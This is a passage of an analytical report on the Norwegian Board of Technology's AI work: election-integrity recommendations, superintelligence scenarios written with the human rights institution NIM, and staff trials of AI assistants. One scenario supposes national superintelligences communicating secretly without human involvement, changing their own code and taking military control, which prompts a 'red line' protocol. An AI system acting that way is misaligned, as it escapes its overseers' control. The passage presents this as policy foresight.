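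The expert group delivered its report seven months before the 2025 vote, and the Board signed its account of the agreement in March 2025. Neither document is therefore evidence of how anyone used AI in the campaign, or of whether the Norwegian parties kept their promise.

### Labelling, fact-checking and foreign disinformation

Recommendation 8, on labelling AI-generated content, depends largely on the European Union. The AI Act contains labelling requirements, but in the summer before the election Norway had only a draft law out for consultation. The expert group had foreseen this gap and wanted the authorities to raise labelling directly with the technology companies in the meantime. The Directorate for Digitalisation already told public bodies to be open about using generative AI to communicate with people, which covers a small part of what the Board wanted.

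There was some progress on recommendation 10, which concerned fact-checking. Media companies, members of the Norwegian Press Association and the fact-checker Faktisk.no asked the government to fund a national centre, at an estimated 6 to 8.5 million euros a year. In its chapter of the European report, the Board wrote that its call for such a centre was "being acted upon". This overstated both the progress and the Board's influence, because the groups had only asked for funding and had their own reasons for doing so.

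Recommendation 11 was for a national function to counter foreign disinformation. Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency has done this kind of work since 2022. Norway's expert group met the agency but did not propose a Norwegian one. It preferred to rely on the intelligence and security services and on a working group of ministries that already dealt with election influence.

The Norwegian Government's *Strategy for Strengthening Resilience to Disinformation (2025–2030)* addresses the wider problem and describes how generative AI has made disinformation easier and cheaper to spread, and more effective. Its chapter on social media, "Hold social media to account", concludes that Norway has trouble enforcing its rules alone because the largest platforms have American or Chinese owners and European headquarters in countries such as Ireland. The government therefore looks to European cooperation.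 The Board's concern also appears in the strategy, but almost every government in Europe shared it.

### The government's own expert group

The government appointed its expert group on 6 June 2024, a week after the Board's report came out, so the report is unlikely to have prompted the decision. Niels Nagelhus Schia of the Norwegian Institute of International Affairs chaired the group, and most of the other members were academics. They met political parties, editors, security agencies and companies such as Meta and TikTok, and visited Helsinki, London, Brussels and Washington.

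The Board was one of the organisations that advised the group in person, and the group's reference list includes a 2023 report on generative AI and freedom of expression that the Board wrote with Norway's national human rights institution. That report and the one from 2024 are the sources of the Board's advice on labelling, campaign rules, fact-checking and foreign disinformation. The group therefore had the Board's analysis available, but the parties had reached their agreement on campaign rules before the group reported.

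The two bodies agreed on much, including the need for labelling and more public awareness of false content. They differed mainly in scope, with the Board concentrating on what voters see and the expert group also looking at how Norway runs its elections. The group recommended keeping paper ballots because officials can recount them even if an attacker disables or alters the computer system. It also recommended a backup for the service that publishes results, and great caution about using AI in election administration.

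The group proposed a contact point for parties and candidates whose accounts were hacked, or removed by a platform without good reason. In meetings with the parties, it had found that they differed widely in how well they knew AI and how much they used it. A small party with little expertise may be willing to follow the rules on deepfakes but not know whom to call if it is targeted by one.

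## Superintelligence scenarios and the Board's own trials of AI

The Board's earlier AI projects dealt with systems that were already available. In 2025 it began to look at future AI that might match or surpass human beings.

The Norwegian Board of Technology first raised the subject in its yearly trend report, which covers five developments where technology matters to politics. AI headed the list in *Tech Trends for the Norwegian Parliament 2025*, published in March 2025. The Board took AI's new ability to reason, plan and act as a sign that artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level AI, "may be just a few years away".

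In May the Norwegian Board of Technology started a project on what artificial general intelligence (AGI) could mean for Norway. The project description, *Scenarios for Artificial General Intelligence*, notes that some experts expect AGI within a few years while others think it requires major scientific breakthroughs. The Board wanted Norway to prepare in either case. It planned to settle on a working definition, describe the technical progress that might lead to AGI, and write scenarios for areas such as research, health care, public administration and national security. Such scenarios describe possible futures to help people compare choices, and are not predictions. An expert group and workshops for stakeholders and citizens were to contribute.

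The Board does not seem to have published the results yet. It gives October 2026 as the project's end date in the European network's project database, but its English publications list still contained no AGI report or AGI scenarios in late November.

Teknologirådet's five trends for 2026 did not include AGI either. They were the militarisation of space, autonomous drones, chatbots, large batteries and critical minerals. The chatbot trend was about people who use AI as a best friend, therapist or romantic partner, with children and young people among the heaviest users. The Board picks trends on which the Storting can act in the coming year, so the omission does not show that it had changed its mind about AGI.

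### A report that assumes superintelligence

*Superintelligence, Power and Human Rights*, from December 2025, is the Board's fullest treatment of very powerful AI so far. The Board wrote it with NIM, Norway's national human rights institution, as the fourth in a yearly series of joint reports. The foreword lists five project leaders, two from the Board and three from NIM, but no expert group.

Teknologirådet and NIM (2025) define superintelligence as machine intelligence that surpasses the human level. They take three versions of it from the philosopher Nick Bostrom: a system that does everything a person can do but much faster, one that combines many intelligent systems, and one that is smarter than people and sees patterns they cannot. Bostrom argued that if people can build a machine smarter than themselves, that machine can presumably build one smarter still. Repeated at high speed, this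 process would be an intelligence explosion. The Board and NIM do not discuss whether such a machine could be conscious, since neither AGI nor superintelligence requires consciousness.

All four scenarios take place in 2030, which the Board and NIM thought near enough to make political action urgent but far enough away for large technical advances. In each, an intelligence explosion has produced superintelligence, and the United States and China lead a race among the great powers. The scenarios build mainly on laws and institutions that already exist or are on the way. They differ at the outset only in who controls the technology: companies, states, a global body or no one. A legal analysis follows each story.

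This way of sorting the futures suits a human rights institution because human rights law gives duties to states on the assumption that they have the power to carry them out. That assumption may fail if someone other than the state, or no one, controls the most powerful technology in society.

### If companies are in control

By 2030 in this scenario, the largest technology companies in the United States and China control the infrastructure, training data and models. They sell superintelligent services to governments, businesses and individuals. Norway buys access for its public sector, which uses the services to process cases, match health care to people's needs and save energy in the municipalities. Waiting lists get shorter, energy use falls in line with the climate targets, and voters and politicians are optimistic.

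The services run in data centres abroad, however, and the companies reveal little about the training data or how the models reach decisions. Norwegians begin to ask whether the models favour American or Chinese interests. When the authorities ask for an explanation of a mistake, the companies answer that they supply the technology "as is" and that the state is responsible for how it uses it. By this time the services have become critical infrastructure, so Norway cannot simply stop using them. European law is little help, because the EU has weakened its AI Act under trade pressure. Some want Norway and Europe to build their own systems, while others doubt they can still catch up.

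Norway would still have a duty to secure human rights on its territory, but it would have little control over the systems that affected them. The companies that controlled those systems would have no direct obligations under international human rights law. Protection against surveillance, manipulation and discrimination would depend on the terms of a contract. Norwegian politicians would need a foreign company's superintelligence even to study the effects of their own proposals. The companies would also have most reason to serve people who could pay, and would give better service to those who handed over more personal data.

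A citizen who wanted to challenge a decision might have to use the company's complaints system. The Board and NIM write that Norwegian courts would have no jurisdiction over the superintelligence and that the reasons for its decisions would belong to the company. The more Norway relied on the service, the harder it would be to insist on Norwegian law. The state would end up negotiating for access to information about systems its own agencies used.

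The claim about jurisdiction is too strong. As the Board and NIM themselves point out, companies have to follow the law in the countries where they operate. A person could also still sue the Norwegian agency that refused them a benefit, but the court might have no way of finding out why the system recommended a refusal. This problem could arise without superintelligence. The Court of Justice of the European Union, which the report quotes, has already warned that it might be impossible to understand why an AI program singled somebody out, and that this could deprive people of an effective legal remedy.

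The steps leading up to the court case are also plausible with ordinary AI. An agency that has reorganised its work around one supplier will find it hard to leave that supplier.

### If states, a global body or no one is in control

In the state scenario, the great powers have taken direct control of the most advanced systems and treat them as strategic tools. Norway spends part of its oil fund on a national AI company that develops a Norwegian superintelligence. In exchange for models and hardware, Norway lets leading technology companies use Norwegian data centres. This deal may be harder to make than the scenario implies, because foreign companies already own most of Norway's data-centre capacity.

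In this scenario, the Norwegian superintelligence helps the government with budgets, emergency planning, energy policy and welfare services. Social and economic rights improve, since the state can provide better and cheaper health care and share the benefits more evenly. Privacy, free speech and the separation of powers are at risk. The police use predictions to step in before people commit serious crimes, and rivalry with other countries' systems gives the government a reason to expand surveillance. Citizens start avoiding opinions that might look dangerous. A new supervisory authority and an ethics council oversee the system, but people find it increasingly hard to overrule its advice.

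The global scenario also starts with rival national systems. American and Chinese intelligence services then discover that their superintelligences have been communicating without human involvement. Soon afterwards, the systems make identical scientific breakthroughs using both countries' confidential data. This frightens the great powers, which agree to slow development and partly roll back the most advanced models. Cooperation between the UN and an organisation initiated by China leads to a new World AI Control Panel. Under a "red line" protocol, no system may contact another state's system, change its own code or take control of military forces without human involvement.

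In this scenario, Norway appoints an AI ambassador, tries to mediate and works with its neighbours on a "social democratic superintelligence", but it still depends on the great powers choosing to cooperate. This is the best of the four futures for human rights. In the Nordic countries, those rights could look much as they do today, with better public services and courts that can still review decisions. Other regions might protect rights far less, because the strongest countries would dominate the negotiations.

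The global scenario also requires the reader to assume the most. In it, countries that have already lost control of their systems regain it, apparently without the systems resisting. The legal analysis adds a global superintelligence with the powers of a court to restrain the others, but does not explain how people would control that one.

In the last scenario, nobody is in charge. Open and leaked models have spread to companies, intelligence services, activists, criminals and private individuals. One open system develops an antibiotic that saves millions of lives, but people in obscure online forums use the same model to make resistant bacteria. Norway still has its laws and ethical guidelines, but they have little effect in practice. All human rights are at risk because no state can protect them. The rich buy private protection, and groups with the most powerful systems may even demand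 their own small states.

### The conclusions

The Board and NIM draw six conclusions from the comparison. Protecting human rights requires that somebody with legal obligations controls superintelligence. A transfer of power from states to companies therefore weakens those rights, and dependence on commercial systems for critical services may weaken both democracy and national security. But a state with superintelligence may become too powerful. Countries probably cannot regulate the technology alone, so global cooperation becomes more important. To keep control of complex systems, the Board and NIM emphasise dispersed power, openness, effective enforcement of the law and systems that outsiders can check.

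The conclusions about companies and states are in tension but compatible. The state should be able to control the technology, and courts, parliament and the press should be able to control the state. The report is much vaguer about how to achieve this. None of its six conclusions names a body that should act, whereas several of the Board's 2024 recommendations on generative AI do.

In 2026, Norwegian politicians became more worried about losing control of AI. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) quotes the prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, as saying that the government would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had announced they were losing control of their products. Støre was speaking after a researcher at the AI company Anthropic had publicly warned about the speed of development, and that warning is a better explanation for his remark than the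 Board's report.

### How likely is any of this?

The scenarios all start by assuming superintelligence, so they cannot show that it is likely. In the English summary of its report, *Superintelligens, makt og menneskerettigheter*, the Board explains that control matters because losing it could have severe consequences, not because superintelligence is guaranteed to emerge.

The full report also has a chapter on the disagreement among experts. On one side are people who expect rapid change. The researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner thought the step from AGI to superintelligence might take only a year. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in a book that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. A survey of 2,778 AI researchers was more cautious about timing, with a 10 per cent chance that machines would outperform people by 2027 and 50 per cent by 2047. (The report describes this as outperforming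 people in most types of task, but the survey question was about every task, which is a harder test.)

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the opposing view that AI is a "normal technology". They distinguish between developing a technology and putting it to use, and argue that even if models improve quickly, organisations face practical obstacles in adopting them, which gives society time to adjust. They see no empirical support for an intelligence explosion, and worry that talk of superintelligence will distract from present problems such as data security, copyright and the concentration of power. The Board and NIM partly share that worry. They say that both companies seeking money and critics warning of disaster can use hype.

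The chapter presents both sides fairly, but the scenarios follow only one. AI reaches superintelligence by 2030 in all four futures, and development slows only in the global one, where the great powers agree to slow it after superintelligence has arrived. The stated premise is that AI gradually gets better and "therefore" an intelligence explosion occurs. This leaves a gap, because gradual improvement leads to an explosion only if AI also speeds up its own development, a point that Narayanan and Kapoor dispute.

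Others have built their scenarios differently. In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) described five futures, including one in which AI's abilities level off. Aldane (2026) reported in *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* that the British government also has five, which it uses to test whether a policy would hold up under different conditions. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tried to predict what would happen. They later explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, while their median estimates were somewhat later. In *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) assessed the likelihood of AGI and found it plausible that it could emerge between 2030 and 2040, or even earlier.

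The Norwegian report would have been more useful with a fifth scenario in which AI progresses slowly, because readers could then see which conclusions depend on superintelligence. The warning about foreign suppliers probably holds either way. The fear that nobody could argue against the state's analysis is much less convincing if the state has only a better version of today's chatbots.

### Figures that have dated, and some mistakes

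The report's figures on AI progress were already old when it came out. They came from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, which in March 2025 had measured how long a task the best models could complete. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, managed tasks that took a person about an hour, and the length of task that the best models could complete had doubled roughly every seven months for six years. The report does not mention that METR required a success rate of only 50%.

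At that pace, the figure would have more than doubled by the report's publication in December and reached about seven hours by November 2026. The Board and NIM noted, however, that a shortage of training data might slow this growth.

This trend makes rapid progress by 2030 more plausible, but good test results do not always carry over to real work. The report cites a study of more than 21,000 tests, in which AI agents looked up answers online and booked flights with the wrong credit card. Almost a year after the report came out, *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues, 2026) still called claims of an imminent AGI apocalypse spurious, and described the reckless expansion of computing in the race for AGI as a bigger threat.

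The report also mixes up two well-known warnings from 2023. It correctly describes the open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, which called for a six-month pause in training AI more powerful than GPT-4. But it also attributes to the letter the claim that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That claim comes from a statement the Center for AI Safety published two months later. The difference matters because some people signed only one of the two, and someone can believe that extinction is a serious risk without supporting a pause.

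The report also misstates the size of Grok 5, a planned model from Elon Musk's company xAI. It gives the model about six million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, but Musk had said six trillion. Neither error affects the scenarios.

### AI in the Board's own office

The Board's strategy required it to find out how much AI could help its own small staff, and it worked on this while writing about superintelligence. It discussed the subject with other European technology assessment bodies in Svalbard and Copenhagen in 2024 and began systematic testing in spring 2025.

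The Norwegian Board of Technology tried AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in three phases of its work: spotting trends and designing projects, carrying out the projects, and communicating the results. Staff logged what they did and how it went. They wanted to know whether AI could support critical thinking, new ideas and learning, as well as automate routine tasks. The risks they considered included bias, loss of privacy and environmental harm.

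*Artificial intelligence in knowledge work*, published by the Norwegian Board of Technology in May 2026, presents the results of the trials and covers 35 cases. In some of them, staff used AI to find relevant experts and stakeholders, look for early signs of new developments, or write scenarios. They also tried virtual expert groups, presumably panels of specialists simulated by AI. The project managers reported the effects they perceived, including the time the work took, and assessed the results for reliability, relevance and legitimacy.

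AI was most useful for testing ideas early in a project and for well-defined tasks such as summaries, translations and meeting notes. It had less effect on productivity, relevance and overall quality than the Board had expected. The English summary does not identify any task as a failure or include rules for when staff should use AI.

Legitimacy is probably the hardest of the criteria for AI to meet. The Board's recommendations carry weight partly because identifiable specialists have discussed them and are prepared to defend them against criticism, for example from industry. Simulated experts cannot defend them this way. A virtual expert group could be a cheap way of finding objections before a meeting, but it could not replace the meeting.

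The study is weak evidence about productivity because the people who used the tools also judged them, and no control group did the same work without AI. A project manager who spends two days on a literature review with ChatGPT can only guess how long it would have taken otherwise, and may overestimate the time saved if they enjoy the tool or underestimate it if they resent it. The 35 cases are also spread over many kinds of work, so there can be only a few of each.

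The Board calls its findings preliminary because the technology is developing fast. It finished the study in autumn 2025, so the models were out of date by the time the report came out. Better models might have raised the Board's productivity more. But the modest results also fit Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between what a technology can do and what an organisation gains from it, since someone still has to check the sources, talk to the experts and decide what to recommend.

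Other technology assessment bodies are facing the same questions. *Generative AI in policy-oriented technology assessment* (Jahnel, Nentwich et al., 2025) examines possible uses, quality criteria and guidelines for the field. *Generative AI and parliamentary TA* (Mehler, Albrecht et al., 2026) describes experiments at the office that advises the German parliament. An office as small as the Board's could hardly run a proper controlled trial alone, but several of these bodies could run one together. They could give similar tasks to staff with and without AI, and have outsiders judge the results without knowing which were produced with AI.
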